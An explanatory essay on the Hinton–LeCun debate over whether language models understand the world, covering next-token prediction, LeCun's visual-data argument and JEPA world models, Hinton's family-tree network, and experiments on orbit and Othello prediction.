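# Hinton versus LeCun: Can Language Alone Teach a Machine to Understand the World?

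## What do Hinton and LeCun disagree about?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who helped develop artificial neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio. They now disagree publicly about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hinton thinks these models understand what people say to them. LeCun thinks their understanding is superficial because text contains too little information about the physical world. He argues that machines should learn mainly from sensory data such as video.

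LeCun spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton at the University of Toronto before joining AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. According to Fortune (2025), at Bell Labs he developed convolutional neural networks, which process images, and a system for reading handwritten digits that at one point handled 10% to 20% of all bank checks in the United States. He was later the founding director of Meta's AI research laboratory and, from 2018 to 2025, the company's chief AI scientist, according to Brown University's *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture*. Hinton is an emeritus professor at Toronto and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

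### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the network does its task well.

For an LLM the task is to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then receives a stretch of text, for example "The glass fell off the table and", and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Suppose the actual next token is "broke", and the network gave it a probability of 0.02. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9. Had the network given "broke" a probability of 0.5, the error would have been about 0.7. An algorithm called backpropagation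 works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Over a whole text the quantity to reduce is

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. This is next-token prediction. It is one form of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden or later parts of the data from the rest, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

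To write, the trained model picks the next token using the probabilities it computes, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Researchers call this autoregressive generation.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hinton believes he built the first neural language model that worked this way. In Sana's podcast interview *Rethinking AI’s power and limits*, he described a small network that learned from triples of symbols. It turned each symbol into an embedding, let the embeddings interact to predict the next symbol's embedding, and used that to predict the symbol itself. About ten years later, he said, Bengio showed that a very similar method could handle real text.

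Developers usually train an LLM further after this stage. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, describes the common method. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and training raises the score of the good ones. If the answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a machine can check it instead. Some systems also generate many candidate answers and use a second network to select the best. LeCun does not count these as "pure" LLMs, so his criticisms do not apply equally to every chatbot. Some chatbots are also multimodal, meaning they learn from images, sound or video as well as text.

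### The dispute since 2023

Hinton did not always think that predicting text led to understanding. In about 2011 he and two students, Ilya Sutskever and James Martens, trained a network on Wikipedia to predict the next character. He told Sana that it worked remarkably well and looked as though it understood, but they could never quite believe that it did.

By 2023 Hinton had changed his mind. He left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks of AI, and said he no longer expected machines more intelligent than people to be decades away. On 27 October he gave a public lecture in Toronto on whether LLMs understand what they are doing and whether AI threatens human existence (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). His answer to people who call chatbots autocomplete was that to predict the next word really well, "you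 have to understand what's being said" (quoted in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, a November 2023 post on a statistics blog).

The argument with LeCun peaked on X, formerly Twitter, in the last week of that month. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, followed it closely. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, he identified two issues: whether deep learning understands anything, and how governments should regulate AI. His later post, *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, dates the exchange on understanding to 25 November. According to Marcus, LeCun argued, as Marcus had for years, that LLMs approximate their training data well without understanding it deeply. In *Disagreement on LLMs*, a reader who shared the exchange on a developers' forum took LeCun to mean that the models mostly regurgitate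 their training text, and Hinton to mean that something deeper is going on.

Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* quotes both men on risk. Hinton complained that LeCun, who thought the risk of an AI takeover was tiny, gave great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of equally qualified experts. LeCun replied that "the assumptions you and those equally qualified experts are making are wrong". Risk and understanding are separate issues, but they are connected, since a machine that understands little is easier to regard as harmless. Marcus sided with Hinton on risk and with LeCun on understanding, where he thought Hinton had only an intuition.

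The dispute over regurgitation was partly about what a network stores. In a clip that apparently came from the October lecture, Hinton said that LLMs cannot be pasting together text from the web, because they store weights and not text. Marcus answered that weights can still reproduce long passages almost exactly, and pointed to about a hundred examples in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. Marcus is right that storing only weights does not rule out memorisation. But his examples do not show that LLMs mainly regurgitate, because a model that can recite some passages may also do much more.

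Both men repeated and sharpened their positions over the next two years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun explains why he thinks autoregressive LLMs will not lead to superhuman intelligence. Two months later he told the *Financial Times* that LLMs "do not understand the physical world", lack persistent memory and cannot reason or plan in any serious sense, as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*. In contrast, Hinton argued at a lecture in Toronto in June 2025 that LLMs understand language rather than merely regurgitate it, and that they can even have subjective experience, as reported by Kalvapalle (2025) in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. His former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, disagreed with him on stage and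 called LLMs "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". In an interview the following month, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton again rejected LeCun's more optimistic view of AI's dangers.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is developing what The Decoder describes as an alternative to LLMs, and had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026. In a lecture at Brown University that month, LeCun said that current systems manipulate language well enough to fool people into thinking they are smart, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

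In *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), a May episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, LeCun discussed why his views had diverged from those of Hinton and Bengio. Hinton's views had certainly changed, since he once doubted that the Wikipedia network understood anything. According to Marcus, LeCun's had changed too, moving towards Marcus's own. But although LeCun's criticism of LLMs is necessarily recent, his research programme is older than they are. He had been trying to teach networks to predict video for at least ten years before text prediction took off.

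### The debate with Adam Brown

In December 2025, the series Scientific Controversies published *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025), a conversation between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a group working on Google DeepMind's Gemini model. It is one of the fullest public tests of LeCun's position, though Hinton did not take part.

The moderator, Janna Levin, asked Brown and LeCun whether LLMs understand meaning. Brown said yes. Two written summaries, both titled *Do LLMs Understand?*, from Thoughtful Technologist and TeamDay, report that LeCun said "sort of", a milder answer than some of his slogans suggest. He granted that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he thinks they lack grounding, a connection between words and perception of, or action on, the things the words refer to.

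Brown compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, in which a very simple rule produces great complexity if it operates for long enough. According to The Decoder, he offered as evidence that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found pathways inside such models for doing mathematics that no one had programmed. LeCun replied that a small child learns within months that objects fall and continue to exist when hidden. By the age of four, he estimates, a child has taken in about as much visual data as there is text in an LLM's training. Yet there was still no robot that could clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher.

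Brown did not think slow learning mattered much, since a chess program plays far more games than any grandmaster and still ends up the better player. This is a fair reply to the complaint that LLMs are inefficient, but it doesn't address the complaint that they are learning from the wrong material. The Olympiad results are strong evidence that LLMs do more than regurgitate, but people do mathematics largely in symbols, so success there is weaker evidence that LLMs understand physical objects such as dishes and tables.

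### What they agree on

Hinton and LeCun both believe in neural networks and think machines can become as intelligent as people. LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will at some point match humans in all domains.

They also agree that prediction is a good way to learn. Hinton told Sana that people probably learn by predicting the next video frame and the next sound, and called this a plausible theory of how the brain works. LeCun has long advocated self-supervised learning. As he explained to Manyika, the hope is that a system trained to predict will grasp the underlying structure of its data. He expected this to happen first with video and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

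Hinton and LeCun disagree less about sensory data than you would think from their slogans. Hinton thinks language alone could be enough to produce a very good model, but that learning is much easier with several senses and then needs less language. He expects a system that can see objects, pick them up and turn them over to reason better about space, and he has said that multimodal models are "clearly going to take over".

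### Two meanings of "understanding"

Hinton and LeCun disagree partly because of the word "understand". Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, survey a wider dispute over whether large language models understand language "and the physical and social situations language encodes". Hinton's account of understanding starts with language, while LeCun's starts with those situations.

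Hinton thinks understanding a sentence means giving its words features that fit together. The features are the numbers in the words' embeddings, and they depend on context. "Bank" should share features with "river" in a sentence about fishing and with "money" in a sentence about loans. To predict well, a network has to find the right features for each word given the others. On this account, understanding doesn't require eyes or hands, so a model trained only on text can understand language.

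LeCun's account is about action. To understand the world is to have a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. In symbols,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ the action and f the model. Such a model makes planning possible. Given a goal, the system can search for a series of actions whose predicted result comes closest to it, including in situations it has never met. LeCun's complaint about pure LLMs is that they contain no search of this kind and simply produce one token after another.

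The falling glass shows how a system could meet one man's standard for understanding but not the other's. Suppose a chatbot explains why the glass broke and what a rubber mat would have changed. Hinton would count that as understanding, because the chatbot has given the words features that fit together. LeCun would ask whether the system could predict where this particular glass will go if someone pushes it, and choose a push that keeps it on the table. A cat might do rather well on LeCun's test while failing Hinton's entirely, and LeCun regards animals as far ahead of current AI in their grasp of the physical world.

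A supporter of Hinton can object that the chatbot's explanation already predicts, in words, what an action would cause. This objection is reasonable, and it means the definitions overlap. How much they overlap in practice depends on how far a verbal prediction can guide a real action, which experiments can test.

### Three separate questions

The claims "language is not enough" and "prediction is understanding" combine three separate questions, although they sound like opposite answers to one. A person could agree with Hinton on one of the three and with LeCun on another.

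**Is the information in the text?** If no one has written down a fact about how objects behave, and nothing in writing implies it, no network can learn it from text, whatever the learning method. LeCun thinks text leaves out a great deal of this information, while Hinton thinks it contains enough for a very good model, even if some spatial facts are hard to learn from it.

**Does next-token prediction extract it?** A text may imply a fact that a network never learns, because simpler patterns already predict the next word nearly as well. Hinton claims that good prediction forces understanding, while LeCun warns that LLMs can look brilliant on familiar questions and then fail on an unusual version of the same one. Models trained only on text provide the most direct evidence on these first two questions, because the success of a model also trained on images or video doesn't show that text was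 sufficient.

**How should a network learn from sensory data?** Hinton and LeCun want networks to learn from much the same data, but they disagree about what a network should predict from it. Hinton told Sana that there is plenty of YouTube video on which a network could practise predicting the next frame, "or something like that". LeCun believes that predicting frames in full detail is a mistake. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can give a probability to every possible next token, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible next frame. He wants networks to predict an abstract representation of what comes next, and has proposed a design for this called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

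## Why does LeCun say text is not enough, and what does he propose instead?

LeCun's best-known argument for sensory data compares the amount of text used to train an LLM with the amount of data that reaches a small child's brain through the eyes. He has published two versions of this calculation, with very different results.

The first is in the slides for LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). An LLM's training text comes to about 10¹³ tokens. At 2 bytes a token that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person would need about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, so 20 megabytes reach the brain every second. Over four years this adds up to

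16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or roughly 50 times as much as the text. On these figures the child overtakes the LLM after about 300 waking hours, which is less than a month.

The second version is in the slides for a New York University seminar, LeCun's *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
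| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Total text, in bytes** | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| **Total vision, in bytes** | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision divided by text | about 55 | about 1.2 |

The estimate for text grew by a factor of 4.5, but the bigger change is a tenfold cut in the estimated amount of data each nerve fibre carries, which is unrelated to AI.

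If a child took in 50 times as much data as an LLM, LeCun could argue that LLMs get too little data. He can't argue this when the amounts are about equal, because doubling the text would put the LLM ahead. Two weaker arguments remain. The first is that a child takes in within four years as much data as a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. This doesn't put an LLM at a disadvantage, because it doesn't read at human speed. The second is that video shows things people seldom write down, such as how a cup tips over. This is the argument that matters, but comparing the amounts of data doesn't support it.

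### Bytes and information

Bytes measure the amount of data, not how much someone learns from it. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by the 2025 estimate but learns very little.

The total also depends on where you measure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses gather at least 1 gigabit a second, while human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits a second. Over 16,000 hours, the first rate gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ bytes and the second about 70 megabytes. Neither figure measures what a child learns, but they differ by a factor of 100 million, which is a good reason not to rely on either version of LeCun's ratio.

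Video is also highly redundant, because most of each frame repeats the one before. LeCun sees this as an advantage, and said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that self-supervised learning works better when the parts of the data are closely related. In data with no redundancy, no part would help to predict another. LeCun is right that redundancy helps learning, but it also means that video's byte count exaggerates how much there is to learn. In *Model Distillation*, a blog post that restates LeCun's argument, Le (2025) adds that text is too scarce as well as too low in bandwidth.

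Text is compact because people have already done the perceiving and written down the results. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" takes 24 bytes and covers every cup anyone has dropped. Fridman put a version of this objection to LeCun, suggesting that a model could work out how cups fall from the stories and jokes in which they do. LeCun replied that people don't need to tell each other what everyone knows from experience, so most information of this type "is just not present in text". The 24-byte sentence supports him to some extent, since you can't work out from it which way a particular mug will tip if you nudge its handle.

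### People born blind or deafblind

People born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they grow up as intelligent as sighted people and cope with the physical world about as well, except where sight is needed. Much the same is true of people who are both deaf and blind. This would be very surprising if the volume of visual data explained why children understand the world.

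LeCun replies that sight is only one of several senses. The Frontier AI Daily Digest (2026) paraphrases him as saying that people can live without sight and hearing, but not without touch, smell, taste and proprioception, the sense of where one's body is. This is too strong for smell, which some people never have. Touch is a better example, because a blind child still picks things up, drops them and feels them resist. Blind people are therefore not evidence that text alone is enough.

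But the reply drops the byte comparison, which counts only data from the eyes. It also shifts the emphasis from watching to acting, whereas LeCun told Fridman that babies learn a lot about physics mostly by watching, before they can do much to the world around them.

### The case against predicting pixels

To train networks on video, LeCun tried the obvious method, which is the one that works for text. He showed a network part of a video and trained it to generate the rest. He told Fridman that these attempts had been "a complete failure".

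But much of a video is unpredictable. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report on LeCun's 2026 talk in Paris, mentions two of his examples. A dropped bottle will predictably fall and perhaps splash, but nobody can tell where every drop will go. And when a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view.

An LLM handles uncertainty by giving every option a probability, but this doesn't work for pictures. Even a small colour picture, 256 pixels by 256, consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible pictures is a 1 followed by about 473,000 zeros, so no network can list a probability for every one.

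A simple video predictor outputs a single picture instead. Suppose training penalises the squared difference between a pixel's predicted brightness ŷ and its actual brightness y. The prediction that minimises the expected penalty, E[(y − ŷ)²], is the average of y. If a bright drop (brightness 255) is equally likely to land on any one of 100 dark pixels (brightness 0), the best prediction is 2.55 for all 100. The network has the odds right, but its picture is a faint smear that matches none of the 100 possible outcomes.

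LeCun and his colleagues tried giving the network an extra input, called a latent variable, to represent whatever could not be predicted from the earlier frames. They also trained networks to fill in missing parts of still images. The resulting representations were much worse for recognising objects than those the same kind of network learned from labelled images, so he blames the training task rather than the network's design.

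In his 2025 slides, LeCun goes further and answers "NO!!!" to the question of whether generative networks can learn from continuous data such as video. This is an overstatement, because diffusion models, which he describes in his conversation with Manyika, learn to turn noise into data step by step, so each run can produce one sharp possibility rather than an average of them all. LeCun's stronger argument is that a network wastes much of its capacity if it has to reproduce details such as every leaf on a windy day.

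### How JEPA works

LeCun proposes predicting embeddings instead. LeCun and Manyika illustrate the general idea with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature and leaves out the position and speed of individual molecules. JEPA is an attempt to make a network find summaries like this by itself.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for video that they developed at Meta with LeCun. Its training repeats four steps:

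1. The training program divides a video clip into small patches and removes some of them.
2. One encoder, a network that turns patches into embeddings, processes the patches that remain. A second encoder processes the complete clip.
3. A predictor network receives the first encoder's embeddings and the positions of the missing patches. From these it predicts the second encoder's embeddings for the missing patches.
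4. The program measures how far the prediction is from the second encoder's output, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

In symbols, the quantity to reduce is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

where x is the incomplete clip, y the complete one, E and Ē the two encoders, P the predictor and Δ the positions of the missing patches. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The network never has to reproduce a pixel, so its embeddings can leave out the leaves.

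Unfortunately, this formula has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If both encoders produce the same embedding for every video, the predictor only needs to output that embedding for the error to be zero.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by updating the two encoders differently. The error never changes the second encoder directly. Instead, its weights θ̄ move a little towards the first encoder's weights θ after each step:

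θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ,

with α close to 1. The second encoder is therefore a slow-moving average of the first. This works in practice, although LeCun's slides admit that "we don't completely understand why". An older method also trains on pairs of different inputs and pushes their embeddings apart, but it copes badly with long embeddings. LeCun prefers a third approach, which adds a penalty when embeddings vary too little between inputs or when their components duplicate one another.

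Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee useful embeddings. An encoder that drops hard-to-predict details could drop important ones, such as whether the car in front is about to brake.

### Can it learn physics by watching?

Psychologists test babies' intuitive physics by showing them a possible scene and a similar but impossible one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible scene.

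Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA processed the first frames of each video and predicted the embeddings of later frames. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the prediction error was larger for the impossible video than for the possible one, so guessing would score 50%.

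V-JEPA scored 98% on a set of videos called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, and two multimodal LLMs, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70% on each of the IntPhys properties.

This is good evidence that a network can learn some physics from watching, without labels or built-in knowledge of objects. It is weaker evidence against language models, because the multimodal LLMs took a different test. They don't predict video, so the researchers showed them both clips and asked which was impossible. V-JEPA was good at noticing when objects vanished or changed shape, but no better than untrained networks on collisions. The researchers also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score for each model and property.

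*IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test that appeared within months, has more complex scenes, with moving cameras and changing shadows. People get about 96% right. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA 2 got 52%.

V-JEPA 2 had trained on more than a million hours of video, though at low resolution. That is over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet babies know before their first birthday that hidden objects continue to exist. This weakens the byte comparison more than any dispute about nerve fibres does, because it suggests that a machine can watch far more than a child and still learn less.

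Perhaps internet video is the wrong kind. Su and colleagues tested this by training V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. It scored 50%, no better than guessing. A pixel-predicting network trained on the same video scored 53%, so JEPA's advantage over pixel prediction had disappeared. But 472 hours is only about 3% of a four-year-old's waking life, and more video of this kind might help. Su and colleagues suspect that the training lacked data about movement and action, since children see the results of what they do. If so, LeCun's reply about touch was closer to the truth than his remark about observation.

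Multimodal LLMs also struggled on IntPhys 2. In *Pixels to Principles* (2025), the best one tested scored about 52%, the same as V-JEPA 2. The *IntPhys 2* paper reports that only recent multimodal models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, did noticeably better than chance. So V-JEPA led multimodal LLMs on the easier tests but not on this harder one, where the best of them may even have done better. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what multimodal models can do in late 2026.

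The two approaches can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with 8 billion weights. The combination scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a benchmark of questions about videos, and set a record for models of its size.

### Planning with actions

A network that has learned only to predict video can't choose actions. To turn V-JEPA 2 into a world model in LeCun's sense, Assran and colleagues kept its encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor predicts the next frame's embedding from the current frame's embedding, the arm's position and an action. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

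The user sets a goal by supplying a picture of it. The system then looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where s is the arm's current position, z the embedding of what the camera now sees and z_goal the embedding of the goal picture. It tries random actions, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new actions around them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and plans again. As LeCun told Fridman, engineers have long planned rocket trajectories in much this way. The difference is that here a network has learned the model from data.

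The researchers tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded robot movements. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
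| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's view that generating video is a wasteful way to plan. However, this was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and the two models differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels rather than embeddings.

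The trials show that a learned world model can guide a robot in an unfamiliar room, but people did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two pictures as intermediate goals, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched to the next goal after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked well.

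Longer tasks are difficult because prediction errors build up from step to step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. LeCun proposes hierarchical planning. To travel from New York to Paris, for example, you first decide to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, and only then to stand up from your chair. In 2024 he told Fridman that nobody really knew how to make AI do this.

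V-JEPA 2 was still a standard example of JEPA's abilities in June 2026, when the survey *World Models* (2026) cited its 2025 results. Besides the robot trials, these included 77.3% accuracy at recognising movements in short clips. In kitchen videos, the model's top five predictions of what a person would do one second later included the right action 39.7% of the time, up from 27.6% for the previous best system. LeCun said in Paris that AMI's video models can already spot impossible events, but The Next Web gives no scores. V-JEPA could already do this on the easier tests in 2025.

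## Why does Hinton say that predicting words produces understanding?

Hinton's argument about LLMs goes back to a small network he built in the mid-1980s, which learned from triples such as "Colin, mother, Victoria". In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) took these triples from two family trees he drew, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. With 12 kinds of relationship, the two trees gave 104 triples.

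Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output the person related to the first in that way. The input represented each person by activating one of 24 units, so it didn't show that Colin and Charlotte were siblings or that Christopher was a grandfather. The network learned an embedding of six numbers for each person and each relationship. It was trained on 100 of the examples, with 1,500 passes through them.

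Hinton tested the network on the other four examples. He ran the whole experiment twice, with different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. This is a tiny test, but a network that had learned only simple associations would have failed it, because in training the first person in each test example had never appeared with the correct answer, only with other people.

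The network learned embeddings that encoded the features it needed for prediction. One of the six units mainly separated English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation (which nobody had labeled), and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the units encoded the first person's sex, probably because the network didn't need it, since the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (a mother is always a woman).

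Hinton saw this as both a theory of meaning and a piece of engineering. His paper describes two rival accounts of concepts, one that defines a concept by its relationships to other concepts and one that treats it as a set of features. The network combined the two by learning the features from the relationships. Hinton pointed out that words resemble his input units, since the form of a word reveals very little about its meaning. Like the network, a person learning a language must work out what words have in common from how other people use them.

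Hinton now says that LLMs understand in much the same way as people do. In 1986 he was more cautious, and suggested describing the units in a way that would avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means". He also thought backpropagation was quite unlike anything known to happen in the brain, so his theory was about what people learn rather than how their brains learn it.

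### From prediction to shared structure

The argument that Hinton gave Sana applies the same idea to LLMs. It has four steps:

1. Old-fashioned autocomplete stored short sequences of words and counted which word most often came next. This isn't enough if the text so far is a question and the next word is the first word of the answer. To predict that word well, a model must use what the question means.
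2. The model can't simply look up the answer. Many questions are new, and the weights don't have room for all the training text. For example, 500 billion weights at 2 bytes each take up 10¹² bytes, about a ninetieth of the text in LeCun's 2025 estimate.
3. The model therefore has to find structure that many pieces of text share, so that it can store the structure once and use it repeatedly.
4. Finding and using this structure is understanding.

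Hinton's favourite example is the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Most people can't answer it, he says, but GPT-4 could. It explained that the energies and timescales are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster, just as more neutrons in a bomb produce further neutrons faster. Both are roughly cases of

dx/dt = kx,

where x is the amount of heat or the number of neutrons and k determines how fast it grows. A network that has learned this pattern once needs to store only the differences between the two cases. Hinton thinks LLMs have found hundreds of analogies like this, including some that people haven't noticed, and that this will make them creative.

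GPT-4's answer is weak evidence on its own, because its training text may have contained the same comparison. The family trees are a better-controlled example. The network gave English people and their Italian counterparts very similar embeddings, which helped it apply what it learned about one family to the other. The drawback was that in all four test examples, the network also slightly activated the correct answer's counterpart in the other family.

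Hinton expects vision and touch to help most with spatial reasoning, although he was impressed by how much of it GPT-4 had learned before it became multimodal. A system that tries to pick things up gets new training data from the results. Hinton thinks these data add to an understanding that language has already produced, whereas LeCun wants to start with them.

### Is understanding the only way to predict well?

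Hinton's first step assumes that a model can't predict really well without understanding. The statistician Andrew Gelman disputed this in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, using himself as the example. In research meetings he often says whatever a problem reminds him of, which is useful to his colleagues even when he understands the problem only superficially. At other times he has to stop and reason step by step, which feels quite different. Gelman thinks Hinton is mistaken about people rather than chatbots, because Hinton overlooks how much people can do by association alone.

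Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter replied in the comments that these quick associations draw on years of logical reasoning, mathematics and simulation. Another reply is that predicting text "really well" includes predicting the results of hard thinking as well as small talk. If a text says "4,127 × 3,589 =", the correct continuation is 14,811,803, and vague associations won't produce it. Gelman's casual remarks may be good completions, but someone who could predict everything he writes would have to reproduce his careful reasoning too.

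This reply works for a perfect predictor, but real LLMs are not perfect. A model can have a low average error and still get most of the difficult words wrong. Hinton told Sana that LLMs would need to use reasoning to correct their first guesses, as the Go program AlphaGo did by exploring possible continuations of a game. Developers now do something similar when they train models on answers that a machine can check. Their success supports Hinton's optimism about neural networks, but it also partly supports Gelman, because this training goes beyond predicting what people wrote.

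Marcus, who thinks LLMs only approximate their training data, cites ChatGPT's claim that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. He suspects it confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Hinton replies that people also make things up. Marcus accepts that people make errors, but says they rarely invent things like this. The family-tree network's slight confusion between counterparts suggests how such mistakes could arise, because the overlap that helps a network generalise can also lead it to mix up two individuals.

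Hinton has a better reply to the claim that networks only approximate their data. He once trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after giving half of the training images the wrong label. The network still made errors on at most 5% of images. This is possible because the right label can still be the most common one among similar images. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, half of the 3s are still labelled "3", while each wrong label appears on fewer than 6% of them.

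The experiment shows that a network can do better than its training data, but the result depends on the errors being scattered. If all the mislabelled 3s had the label "8", the two answers would be tied. Marcus could also say that averaging over similar images is what he means by approximation. A stronger test is whether a network can use what it has learned for a new task.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

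Some early evidence for Hinton's view came from Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In 2023 they reported that they could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, although they had never shown it a board.

But a network may contain information that it doesn't use elsewhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

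F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network predicted forces poorly, though this should be easy for a network that already uses Newton's law to predict orbits. When the researchers searched for formulas that described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense and leaves out the distance.

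Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Like the family-tree network, which ignored the first person's sex, these networks had learned what they needed to predict the next item. This is a serious problem for Hinton's first step, because it shows that a network can predict very well with only part of the understanding a person would expect.

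*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the orbit result depends partly on how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this badly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the actual coordinates and added random noise during training so that small errors would matter less.

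What these networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they were given. When a network was given only the last two positions, the researchers could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). When it was given 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but the measurements of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998). The network given 100 positions resembled Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses, and the one given two resembled Newton, who explained why they do.

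These results fit Hinton's view better than the nonsensical formulas did, because an ellipse is real structure. But the Kepler-like network made the more accurate predictions, so better prediction doesn't always lead to the deeper explanation.

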